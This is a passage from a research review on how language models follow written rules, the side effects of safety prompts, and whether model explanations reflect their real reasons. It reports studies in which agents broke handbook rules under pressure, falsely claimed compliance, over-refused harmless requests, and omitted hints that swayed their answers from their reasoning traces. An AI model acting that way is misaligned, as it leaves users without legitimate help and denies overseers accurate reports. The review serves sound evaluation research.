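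This result may not count against the remedies that worked on SafePyramid, because the task is different. Organising a policy helps a guard find the exception that applies, but doesn't help it notice that the facts needed to apply the exception are missing. If a user of the pharmacy's assistant mentions being "in year 11", a clearer statement of rule C won't settle whether they are under 18. Lu and colleagues suspect that strong models force a decision when they should hold back, and point out that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 10.6% and 7.4% on cases where neither the text, the image nor the pair was enough. But forcing decisions wouldn't explain why the same two models scored just 16.2% and 8.2% on cases where the text, the image and the pair were each enough.

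### Rules that contradict what a model has learned

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that contradict ordinary knowledge, unlike SafePyramid's invented frameworks, which are only unfamiliar. Models read a commentary on a football penalty shootout and named the winner. In some versions, a team scored by missing the net, or the team with the fewest points won. The counting was equally easy in every version, so a drop in accuracy would suggest that a model was relying on the usual rules of football instead of the stated ones.

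Two reasoning models got every question right under every set of rules. Other models were less accurate when the rules awarded points for misses. Average accuracy fell from 98.8% to 95.6% for the cheaper ones and from 93.7% to 84.6% for a group of more expensive ones. Gemma-2-27B fell from 81% to 48%. Most of these models were old when the study came out, and the reasoning models' results suggest that models now have little trouble following a small, fully stated set of inverted rules.

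Albright and colleagues also report that models scored lower under every set of rules when given three worked examples. However, they tested this on questions from the half of the prompts that models had answered worst, so harder questions could explain much of the drop. The result is not enough to conclude that a pharmacy should leave examples out of its rules.

Newer models still have some trouble with rules that go against their habits in longer tasks. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 frontier models as coding agents, which use tools to carry out programming tasks in many steps. All 12 followed rules that opposed their usual behaviour less often than rules in general, by an average of 5.81 points. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of an older model, GPT-4o, found a starker gap. The model guided people through reflection exercises, and its instructions included a limit of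 two sentences per reply and a rule against being overly agreeable. Replacing a vague request for brevity with the two-sentence limit cut the average reply from 3.8 sentences to 2.3, but no wording in either of the two prompts studied got the model to challenge the participants.

A pharmacy should expect the same pattern. Its model will probably follow "Use no more than 40 words" more reliably than "Contradict customers who are wrong about their medicine", because models readily limit their length but tend to agree with people. The word limit is also much easier to check, since a program can count the words.

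### Several rules in one reply

For a model that has to obey rules while writing, the number of rules matters in a way that simple multiplication partly explains. ComplexIF, published in November 2026, has two sets of conversations. One uses format rules that a program can check, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. The other uses rules about matters such as tone, role or scope, and model judges check most of those. A reply passes only if it meets every rule:

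$$\text{pass} = v_1 \times v_2 \times \cdots \times v_k,$$

where each $v$ is 1 if the reply meets that rule and 0 if it doesn't. On the format rules, the average pass rate fell from 33.4% with one rule to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The share of individual rules that the models met hardly changed. Each rule was about as hard as before, but there were more chances to break one.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed every format rule in 48.4% of the conversations. Xu and colleagues kept only conversations in which a strong model satisfied all the rules at least once in eight attempts, so impossible combinations can't explain the failures. Rules about tone and scope, which are closer to a business's policy, were much easier. Models followed 90.6% of these rules individually and passed between 53.0% and 76.5% of the conversations, which had 6.8 such rules on average. Most of the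 open models ran without reasoning, and turning it on raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% on the format rules.

System prompts can contain far more than three rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules, mostly words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of its essays when given 10 rules, 23.8% when given 40, and none when given 80. No model did so in more than 2% of its essays with 80 rules. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that meets each rule 95% of the time would meet 80 independent rules together less than 2% of the time. But Eliav reports the same collapse for the five rules that were present in every version, including the number of paragraphs and the closing sentence, so adding rules also made the original ones harder to follow.

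As in RuLES, putting rules in the system message had no general advantage. With 160 rules, Claude Haiku scored 6.6 points higher when the rules were in the user's message, and Gemini Flash scored 8.7 points lower.

Some failures are the fault of whoever wrote the rules. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) combined up to 20 instructions at random, and some of them contradicted each other. For example, a reply can't consist of JSON, a format for structured data, and also open with a title. The paper had a model rewrite the instructions once, grouping related ones, merging duplicates and stating which should take priority in a conflict. This helped smaller, faster models, but the strongest ones didn't need it.

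Models might also lose track of early instructions in long conversations. Xu and colleagues found no sign of this between four and ten user turns. In the GPT-4o audit, however, 82% of replies early in a session kept to the length limit, compared with only 62% after the fifteenth turn. These results are compatible, since the audited sessions ran longer and the model was older.

### Handbooks and unattended agents

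Businesses increasingly want agents to follow a full manual when they work. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 65 office tasks in fictional companies, each governed by a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. In one task, the agent schedules exit interviews at a university. Programs then check that the calendar contains the right three interviews and exactly 286 events in total, to catch any other additions or deletions. A trial passes only if it meets all of the task's criteria, which average 12.7 per task.

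The best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of trials. Allowing one failed criterion roughly doubled the leaders' scores. The pass rate measures competence as well as obedience, because an agent also fails if it leaves a column out of a spreadsheet, and only 28% of the criteria concern forbidden actions. Still, the recurring failures that Panavas and colleagues describe are mostly failures to act on the rules. Agents gave in to a plausible email from someone the handbook didn't authorise, or carried out a required check and then acted against its result. They also lost track of details of the rules as the work went on, and reported that they had complied when they hadn't.

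An agent may break a rule even when it has read the rule correctly. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models tasks that they couldn't complete without breaking a rule. For example, a finance procedure might require two signatures for a payment while the payment tool shows that one is missing. The agent should do whatever the rules allow and then stop. In one version the user states the rule in the request, and in the other it appears only in a company document that the task points to.

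| Average share of runs that broke the rule | Ordinary run | Run with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| User states the rule | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Rule is in a document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The pressure consisted of instructions to finish the task and automatic messages that told the agent to keep working when it stopped early. Under pressure, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In 89% of a sample of these violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. It usually cited the user's goal as its excuse.

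The averages combine two very different groups. With the rule in a document and no added pressure, six models broke it in 50% to 66% of runs and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. Under pressure, rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. All 12 models, however, broke document rules more often than rules the user stated. The easiest precaution that Lee and colleagues' results support is for operators to repeat the few most important rules in the request itself, instead of trusting the agent to give a manual the same weight.

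The newest models still differ widely in how well they follow instructions. *MultiVerse* (2026) added instructions about behaviour to agents' tasks and sorted the violations into nine categories. GPT-6 Astra broke 1.1% of the instructions about when to ask for clarification and when to proceed, a category in which models did poorly on average. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest violation rate in every category.

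## What adding rules does to truthfulness, bias and refusals

A rule can change a model's answers to questions the rule doesn't apply to. If a pharmacy adds the rule "never help anyone misuse medicine", its assistant may refuse to tell a parent how to keep tablets away from a toddler. The pharmacy would miss this if it only tested whether the assistant refuses to help people who plan to misuse medicine.

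Si and colleagues surveyed 27 papers on training-free methods and found that 22 aimed to reduce unsafe outputs or jailbreaks. Truthfulness and bias received much less attention, and the papers rarely analysed side effects such as over-refusal. They also used different test sets, which made their results hard to compare. Si and colleagues therefore ran eight representative methods through the same tests on four open models: Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B.

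### The same tests for every method

The main tests were:

- **HarmBench**, a set of harmful requests. The score is the share that the model refuses.
- **XSTest**, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The score is again the share refused, so lower is better.
- **TruthfulQA**, multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions.
- **BBQ**, questions about people from different social groups, written to bring out stereotypes. The score is the share of correct answers.
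- **MMLU**, multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

A separate model, Gemma 3 27B, also rated open-ended answers from 1 to 10.

The table covers two prompts that contain written rules: the default safety prompt published with Llama 2, and Goal Prioritization, which ranks safety above helpfulness. Each cell gives the score with no added prompt, then with the safety prompt, then with Goal Prioritization.

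| Model | Harmful requests refused | TruthfulQA | BBQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67.5 → 90.0 → 99.0% | 48.7 → 50.4 → 46.3% | 86.7 → 76.8 → 47.0% | 55.6 → 52.1 → 32.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.5 → 100 → 100% | 31.5 → 32.3 → 28.5% | 46.1 → 42.1 → 43.7% | 23.7 → 22.0 → 22.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5 → 97.5 → 94.0% | 30.7 → 36.1 → 34.6% | 83.7 → 73.9 → 50.0% | 45.4 → 28.4 → 22.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0 → 97.5 → 100% | 41.1 → 43.3 → 42.4% | 94.8 → 92.4 → 65.5% | 63.8 → 55.7 → 22.2% |

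Both prompts made every model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. On Mistral-7B, over-refusal rose from 9% to 23% with the safety prompt and to 38% with Goal Prioritization. The tradeoff was worst for Llama 2 7B, which already refused 98.5% of harmful requests. The safety prompt could add only 1.5 points to that, but it raised over-refusal from 40% to 91%. The same prompt raised over-refusal far less on the newer models, from 5% to 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0% to 3% on Llama-3.1-70B.

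BBQ accuracy fell on all four models with both prompts, and also with SAGE and Intention Analysis, the two methods that make a model judge a request before answering it. TruthfulQA scores rose on all four models with the plain safety prompt, fell on all four with SAGE, and fell only on the two older models with Goal Prioritization. These results are more mixed than the study's summary suggests. Si and colleagues warn that input-level methods can make models less truthful.

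Goal Prioritization also weakened watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that let software recognise machine-written text. On Mistral-7B, the share of tokens from the watermark's preferred list fell from 30.5% to 23.6%, a drop that testing only for harmful replies would not detect.

### Problems with the scores

Some of these changes are large enough to raise doubts about the measurements. Software counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list, which includes "I'm sorry" but also "illegal", "harmful" and "I must". A helpful answer warning that a mixture of cleaning products is "harmful" would count as a refusal. The problem is probably worst for SAGE, because its prompt tells the model to discuss whether the request is harmful. With SAGE, Mistral-7B appeared to refuse every harmless request in XSTest, yet the ratings of its ordinary answers rose from 8.2 to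 9.1.

Phrase matching can also err the other way, by making a model look more willing to help with harmful requests than it is. One steering method damaged Llama-3.1-70B so badly that its open-ended answers received the lowest possible rating. Its refusal rate on harmful requests was 0%, presumably because broken text contains no refusal phrases, so that rate doesn't show that the model gave harmful help.

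The MMLU scores are even harder to trust. The questions have four options, so guessing should give about 25%, but several models scored about 22% with an added prompt. Llama 2 7B scored only 23.7% without one. Five pairings of model and prompt scored exactly 22.0%, which could happen if the scoring procedure picked the same letter every time. Goal Prioritization tells the model to write out its thoughts before its final response, so the scoring may miss the answer if it only checks for a letter at the start. With Goal Prioritization, Llama-3.1-70B fell from 63.8% to 22.2% on MMLU, but its rating on one set of open-ended questions rose from 8.95 to 9.30, so the drop probably doesn't reflect a loss of knowledge.

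A format failure may also explain part of the drop on BBQ, but so could excess caution. Some BBQ questions leave out the facts needed to answer them, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Others supply the facts. A prompt that makes a model more cautious could help with the first kind and hurt with the second. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested prompts meant to reduce bias and found that accuracy rose on the ambiguous questions and dropped sharply on the clear ones. Si and colleagues report one score for both kinds, so a lower figure could mean more stereotyping or more refusals to draw an obvious conclusion, and these problems need different fixes.

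### Steering, decoding and combinations

Methods that act inside the model or on its output have side effects too. One form of activation steering, built from examples of sycophancy, came closest to improving safety, truthfulness and bias together. On Llama-3.1-70B, it raised refusals of harmful requests from 88.0% to 97.5% and TruthfulQA from 41.1% to 44.3%, while BBQ fell slightly, from 94.8% to 94.6%. But the rating of open-ended answers fell from 8.95 to 6.40. A different steering method, aimed at bias, raised Mistral-7B's BBQ score from 86.7% to 89.3% but cut its refusals of harmful requests from 67.5% to 51.0%.

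ROSE, an output-level method that penalises the tokens a "reverse" prompt favours, reduced refusals of harmful requests from 90.5% to 83.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 88.0% to 70.0% on Llama-3.1-70B. These results contradict Si and colleagues' own conclusion that output-level methods bring modest but consistent gains in safety. They suspect that a reverse prompt does not easily bring out unsafe replies in these models, which would leave ROSE with few unsafe tokens to penalise. ROSE raised truthfulness on all four models, by up to 14 points, but lowered BBQ accuracy on all four, by up to 19. DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of a model's later and earlier layers, changed most scores only slightly.

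Combining methods may not cancel out their side effects. Si and colleagues tried eight combinations, each with one input, one internal and one output method, and none improved safety, truthfulness and bias together. The combination they consider best raised refusals of harmful requests to 100% and the TruthfulQA score from 31.5% to 33.7%, but the BBQ score fell from 46.1% to 42.9% and over-refusal rose from 40% to 83%. They chose the eight by hand and tested them only on Llama 2 7B, which had almost no room to improve on safety, so other combinations might still work. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* lists how layered methods interact as an open problem.

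### More caution or better judgment

A pharmacy wants its rules to help the assistant tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If the rules only make it more willing to refuse, it will catch more harmful requests by turning away more honest customers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, separates the two effects. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

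$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A higher $d'$ means the model's refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower $c$ means the model refuses both kinds more readily.

In Si and colleagues' figures for Mistral-7B, $H$ is 67.5% and $F$ is 9.0% with no added prompt, which gives $d' = 1.79$ and $c = 0.44$. With the safety prompt, $H$ is 90.0% and $F$ is 23.0%, so $d' = 2.02$ and $c = -0.27$. Separation improved by 0.23, while the threshold for refusing fell by 0.71, about three times as much. On Llama 2 7B, the same prompt made separation worse. After a standard correction for shares of 100%, $d'$ fell from about 2.4 to 1.5.

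Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this analysis to 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as refusing unsafe requests, answering directly or asking for clarification. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt prioritized refusing unsafe requests ($c$ averaged 0.30) than when it prioritized answering directly (0.55). The effect on $d'$ was smaller and varied between models.

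More explicit wording didn't help the models tell requests apart either. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote each priority in a vague version, an explicit version with stated conditions, and a version that also said what to do in uncertain cases. Across the three versions, $c$ fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, while $d'$ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. $d'$ varied far more between models, with averages from 0.98 to 3.02 among the ten open models, which all received the same 850 requests.

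The evidence on the three strongest models is limited, since each received only 28 to 30 of the XSTest requests in this analysis and ran at low reasoning effort. The labels came from Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with a human rater on 18 of the 21 replies that the rater called refusals but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater called safe partial help. The prompts also differ from a pharmacy's policy, because a sentence such as "Be safety-first when responding" adds no information about which requests are harmful. The rule that leaflet doses are allowed does add information, so it could improve the assistant's judgment as well as move its threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth didn't test rules of that kind.

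Other recent tests also suggest that safety prompts lower the threshold for refusing. *Please refuse to answer me!* found that prompts ranking safety above helpfulness made Qwen3-8B refuse more harmless requests on three test sets. *AOR-Bench* (2026) generally found the same in models that take spoken input, although the prompts hardly affected one of them, MiMo-Audio. Even without added rules, models in *aiXamine* (2026) that resisted jailbreaks better tended to do worse on over-refusal, with a moderate correlation of −0.39.

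### A rule against premature diagnosis

Rules can make a model withhold good answers even when the request is harmless. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four models on medical questions, many of which lacked important facts. One prompt asked for an accurate and safe answer. The other told the model to list the evidence it had and lacked, judge whether it had enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it didn't.

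Across 1,200 pairs of answers, the share that a model judge considered unsafely overconfident fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. Afrasyab then checked cases that contained all the facts needed for a diagnosis. There, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, because the models often declined to commit themselves. The balance differed enormously between models:

| Model | Fall in overconfident answers (points) | Fall in correct diagnoses (points) |
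|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.0 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.0 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.3 | 10 |

The overall loss of 30 points isn't typical of the four models. Their losses average only about 19 points, so Gemini 3.5 Flash must account for a disproportionate share of the cases. GPT-5.5 shows that a model can become more careful about incomplete cases without giving up on complete ones. Operators can't tell what a rule will do from its wording, so they need to test it on both questions the model should answer and questions it shouldn't.

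The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, measured a 13.1-point drop in overconfidence, compared with the first judge's 24.7. Two doctors reviewed cases that the first judge rated dangerous and Claude Sonnet 5 did not, and they agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 in all 46 they could assess. To test whether the judge was only responding to the prompt's layout, Afrasyab kept the headings but told the model to commit to an answer. The judge rated 79.8% of those answers overconfident, so it was responding to the content. The losses in correct diagnoses rest on a single model's verdicts, which no doctor has checked.

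### Rules against bias

The Llama 2 safety prompt and Goal Prioritization concern safety in general. Das Antar, Huan and Banovic, in *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?* (2025), tested rules written for particular decisions, including rules meant to prevent bias. GPT-4o judged the quality of résumés and predicted whether defendants would reoffend. For each task, the researchers wrote seven rules and estimated which ones brought the model's answers closer to experts' labels for the résumés or to whether the defendants reoffended.

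Adding rules produced small gains. On résumés, the best selection method used learned probabilities to switch rules on or off at random for each résumé, and it raised the F1 score from 0.65 without rules to 0.71. An employer would presumably have to apply the same rules to every applicant, and the best fixed set reached only 0.68. For predictions of reoffending, the scores were 0.62 without rules, 0.66 with random switching and 0.63 with the best fixed set. Rules that helped on their own sometimes added nothing when combined with a similar rule, or cancelled each other out.

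Telling GPT-4o to ignore names, gender and ethnicity barely changed its F1 score for judging résumés and slightly lowered its score for predictions about defendants. Das Antar and colleagues suggest that these rules may have removed useful context. But F1 measures how closely the model's answers match the labels, not whether it treats groups equally. A rule could make decisions fairer without raising F1, so the study can't show whether the rules reduced bias.

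### Time and money

Si and colleagues also measured what each type of method costs to run. The figures below are for Llama 2 7B.

| Method | Input tokens | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| No added method | 86 | 8.6 |
| Safety prompt | 216 | 8.5 |
| Goal Prioritization | 896 | 8.2 |
| Activation steering towards refusal | 86 | 10.8 |
| DoLa (later layers) | 86 | 10.4 |
| ROSE | 410 | 19.3 |

Goal Prioritization made the input ten times longer but didn't slow the model down. A model processes input tokens in parallel but generates its reply one token at a time, and the replies were about a quarter shorter. A customer of a commercial service would still pay for the longer input. ROSE roughly doubled the time on both Llama 2 7B and Llama-3.1-70B because it needs a second set of scores for every token.

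Following written rules can add more to the cost of running an agent than reading them does. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on programming tasks with and without the instruction files that developers keep alongside their code for agents to read. Files written by a model raised costs by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other, with no significant effect on how many tasks the agents solved. With files written by developers, the success rate was 2.4 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance, and the average cost also rose.

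The agents followed the files' instructions well, so they ran more tests and explored more of the code. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only requirements that an agent wouldn't find in the project's ordinary documentation, such as an unusual coding convention.

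## Do the stated reasons report what decided the case?

An assistant can follow all its rules and still give a reason that played no part in its decision. Nobody can detect this by reading the reason, so researchers change the input, the written reasoning or the model's internal activity, then run the model again and compare the answers.

In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) distinguish incomplete explanations, which leave out something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that had no influence. They illustrate incompleteness with an example from *Walk the Talk?*, in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. It preferred the woman in 74% of its answers. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders but kept their ages and skills the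 same, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. The explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

The pharmacy assistant's sentence about the leaflet would be unsound if the leaflet made no difference to the reply, and incomplete if the customer's good spelling also helped them get the dose.

### Hints that go unmentioned

An influence that an explanation leaves out is hard to notice unless you know what to look for, so in the hint test researchers add a known one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and an explanation that doesn't mention the hint has left out a cause.

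Turpin and colleagues established this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. Models then chose A more often on the new question too, and justified the choice with arguments about the question's content. Turpin and colleagues also found that social stereotypes could sway answers without appearing in the reasoning.

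Reasoning models write long traces, so they have more room to mention such influences. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Their score allows for answers that would have switched by chance:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{m}{\alpha},\, 1\right),$$

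where $m$ is the share of switched answers whose trace mentions the hint and $\alpha$ is the estimated share of switches that chance doesn't explain. If 18% of the traces mention the hint and a tenth of the switches were chance, the score is 0.18/0.9, or 20%.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran a larger study on 11 models in December 2025. The questions came from exams, and every hint pointed to a wrong option. Some hints looked like metadata marking an option as verified. Others were statements that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B.

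| System prompt | Responses that mention the hint |
|---|---|
| Think step by step | 20.7% |
| The same, plus a notice that someone is monitoring the reasoning | 21.8% |
| The same, plus an instruction to look for hints and report them | 100% |

With the first prompt, GPT-5.2 mentioned the hint in 2.0% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5%. The notice about monitoring made no significant difference overall.

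The 20.7% is not comparable with the figures from Chen and colleagues, because it covers all the trials, including those where the model ignored the hint and worked out its own answer. In those trials, there was no influence to report. The figure still matters to anyone who hopes to spot planted text by reading traces, because most traces wouldn't mention the text.

Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. That doesn't follow, because the question was still in the conversation, and a model could find the hint by rereading it even if it had missed the hint when it first answered.

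The instruction to report hints lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and raised the share of answers that followed the wrong hint by 23.7 points. Models also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of control trials that contained none, but some of these reports may be artefacts of the scoring software, which counted any response with a word such as "hint" or "notice" as a mention. Even "I notice no hints" would count. This scoring could also have inflated the 100% reporting rate, and when Mehta tried the instruction with seven types of hint, the rate was 85% to 90%.

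Hints about a user's opinion were the riskiest of the seven types. Models followed them in 45.5% of trials and mentioned them in 43.6%. A pharmacy customer can give such a hint unintentionally by writing "I think it's two tablets". If the assistant agrees and cites the leaflet, a pharmacist can check the number but can't tell from the citation whether the customer's guess influenced the answer.

### Changing the reasoning instead of the question

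Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, left the question alone and interfered with the model's reasoning trace in four ways:

- They cut the trace short after each sentence and asked for an answer at that point.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning and let the model continue.
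- They replaced the whole trace with rows of dots.

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original trace multiplied the two figures and reached the right answer, 7.2%. When 24% was changed to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67%, so the written step affected the answer.

How much the answer depended on the trace varied widely between tasks. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Difficulty is probably one reason, since without a trace the model got 96% of the easiest science questions right but only 28% of the algebra problems. When it already had an answer, the reasoning it wrote made almost no difference. But difficulty isn't the only reason, because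 answers to a set of logic questions depended on the trace more than most, even though the trace hardly improved their accuracy.

Replacing the trace with dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of a trace. Rewording the traces left performance about the same, which is evidence against the idea that their wording carried hidden information. Larger models generally depended less on their traces than smaller ones.

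Lanham and colleagues do not treat dependence as a full test of whether a trace is accurate. A trace can influence the answer and still omit another influence, as the hint tests show, and a trace written after the model has settled on an answer can still describe the process correctly. The experiments used a 175-billion-parameter model from 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but the effect of difficulty is relevant to the pharmacy. Deciding whether to repeat a dose from a leaflet is easy for a current model, so its reasoning may matter as little to the answer as it did for the science questions.

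### Can a faithful reason leave out the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava object that a trace that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, and they support this with several experiments. In their December 2025 reply, they first reproduced the usual result. With three small open models and three types of hint, the test marked at least 80% of traces as unfaithful in every setting. They then examined those traces in other ways.

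Replacing each trace with three dots changed up to 60% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers, depending on the hint, which means many traces had affected the answer even though they didn't mention the hint. A second method edits a model's weights until it unlearns one step of its reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes. At least half of the Llama-3.2-3B traces that could be tested this way contained a step that affected the answer. Results for other models were uneven. Gemma-3-4b did better on the dots test and worse on the unlearning test.

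Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the trace that the model writes for it. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint and $c_h$ the trace written under the hint. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted option, then on average over the questions

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

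The indirect effect measures how much a hint changes the answer through the trace alone. The model is given the plain question and a trace generated with the hint, but not the hint itself. If the hinted option rises from 10% to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points. With a hint from "a Stanford professor", the indirect effect was above zero for every small model on every task, even though the traces didn't mention the professor.

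These traces therefore influenced the model's answers. But the result is also consistent with the hint leading the model to write arguments for the hinted option, which then make that option more likely. In that case, a reader would see the arguments without learning about the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava tested whether traces leave out the hint because they compress the reasoning. They sampled 128 traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4b with the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% at $k = 16$. However, this chance rises with $k$ whatever causes the omissions. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 traces would mention it 89% of the time. A customer also normally sees one explanation rather than 16.

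With the small models, extra samples hardly helped for hints hidden in metadata or in black squares beside the suggested answer. The paper treats this contrast as evidence that the measure can distinguish compression from real unfaithfulness, but extra samples would also hardly help if the models almost never mentioned these hints. The measurements are also noisy, because the model that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint had only 36% precision and 31% recall. The results with dots and unlearning held when the researchers kept only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

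### A test on the model's internal concepts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside the model. Their test, from September 2026, uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often describe them in words. The test has three steps:

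1. The model answers directly, and the researchers record which features are active at that point.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and then answers, and they record the active features again.
3. They take the features active both times, subtract them from the direct run, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

In five open models with at most 9 billion weights, removing the features that the two runs shared lowered the probability almost as much as removing an equal number of the strongest features. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen features that the runs did not share had almost no effect. The models therefore use much of the same internal processing when they reason in writing as when they answer directly.

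Overlap poorly predicted the size of the effect. A case with above-median overlap was only about 8% more likely than usual to have an above-median effect. This undermines any method that judges an explanation by how closely its concepts resemble the model's own, without removing them to test their effect. In case studies, some features with a large effect had no counterpart in the written reasoning, a gap that also appears in the hint tests.

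The study covers only questions where the direct answer and the reasoned answer agreed, so it provides little evidence about cases in which reasoning changed the model's answer. It also measures whether shared features matter, not whether the sentences describe them, so a model could score well and still tell a customer something false about its reasons.

### Editing the fact a rationale cites

The pharmacy's customers would see a short reason, often written after the decision. A more direct test of such a reason is to change the fact it cites and ask again. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) did this with images in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. A model answers a question about an image and names the feature it based its answer on. An image editor then alters that feature. If the model answered "doctor" and cited a stethoscope,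 the editor might replace the stethoscope with headphones. The explanation passes if both the new answer and the new explanation reflect the change.

Average scores over 120 examples ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, made by the same company as the top scorer. When Qwen3-235B chose the edits and judged the results, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 0.555. Some failures may also be reasonable, since a man in a white coat may well be a doctor even after an edit removes his stethoscope.

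Researchers can get round that ambiguity by comparing the stated reason with another possible one. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) used a statistical model of past choices to infer which attribute had driven each decision. In 314 cases, the inferred attribute differed from the one the language model had named. Removing the named attribute changed 36.0% of these choices, while removing the inferred one changed 59.2%. The stated reasons had some influence, but the statistical model identified the influences better. These figures cover only cases where the two disagreed, so the stated reasons would presumably do better over all decisions.

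### Removing the cited rule

For a rationale that cites a rule, the corresponding test is to delete the rule and run the case again. Suppose an adult asks the pharmacy assistant for the leaflet dose. The assistant gives the dose, names the leaflet and cites rule B, which permits this. The pharmacy removes rule B from the system message, keeps rules A and C, and sends the same question again. Because sampling makes replies vary, it does so 100 times with each version of the rules. Two assistants might behave like this:

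| | Doses given with rule B | Doses given without rule B |
|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 96 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Second assistant | 96 of 100 | 95 of 100 |

The first assistant gave the dose because of rule B, so citing that rule reported a cause. The second would have given the dose without rule B, so its citation did not report a cause, even though it correctly justified the reply under the full set of rules. If the pharmacy withdrew the exception in rule B, the second assistant would keep giving doses, and each one would break rule A.

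Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on structured reasons in *Breaking the Chain*. Twelve models filled in a checklist, a rubric or another intermediate structure and then gave a decision that followed from it by a fixed calculation. When the models graded chemistry answers, for instance, each rubric item they marked true added points to the score. The researchers then changed some of the entries and asked for the decision again. For the pharmacy, this would be like changing "under 18: yes" to "no" in a structured verdict and seeing whether the final decision changed.

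Before the edit, a model's decision usually matched its own checklist. On a fact-checking task, the decision matched 72% of the time on average before the edit, but only 49% of the time both before and after it. The gap was around 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks and smaller on the other. Some large models also had a wide gap. On a task about predicting the output of code, Qwen3-235B fell from 74% to 16%, perhaps because it could work out the output from the code without its trace.

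A model that can still see the original text has good reason to ignore an edit that makes a correct checklist entry false. Yet the models tended to follow edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them. The corrections came from cases the models had initially got wrong, so those cases may simply have been harder.

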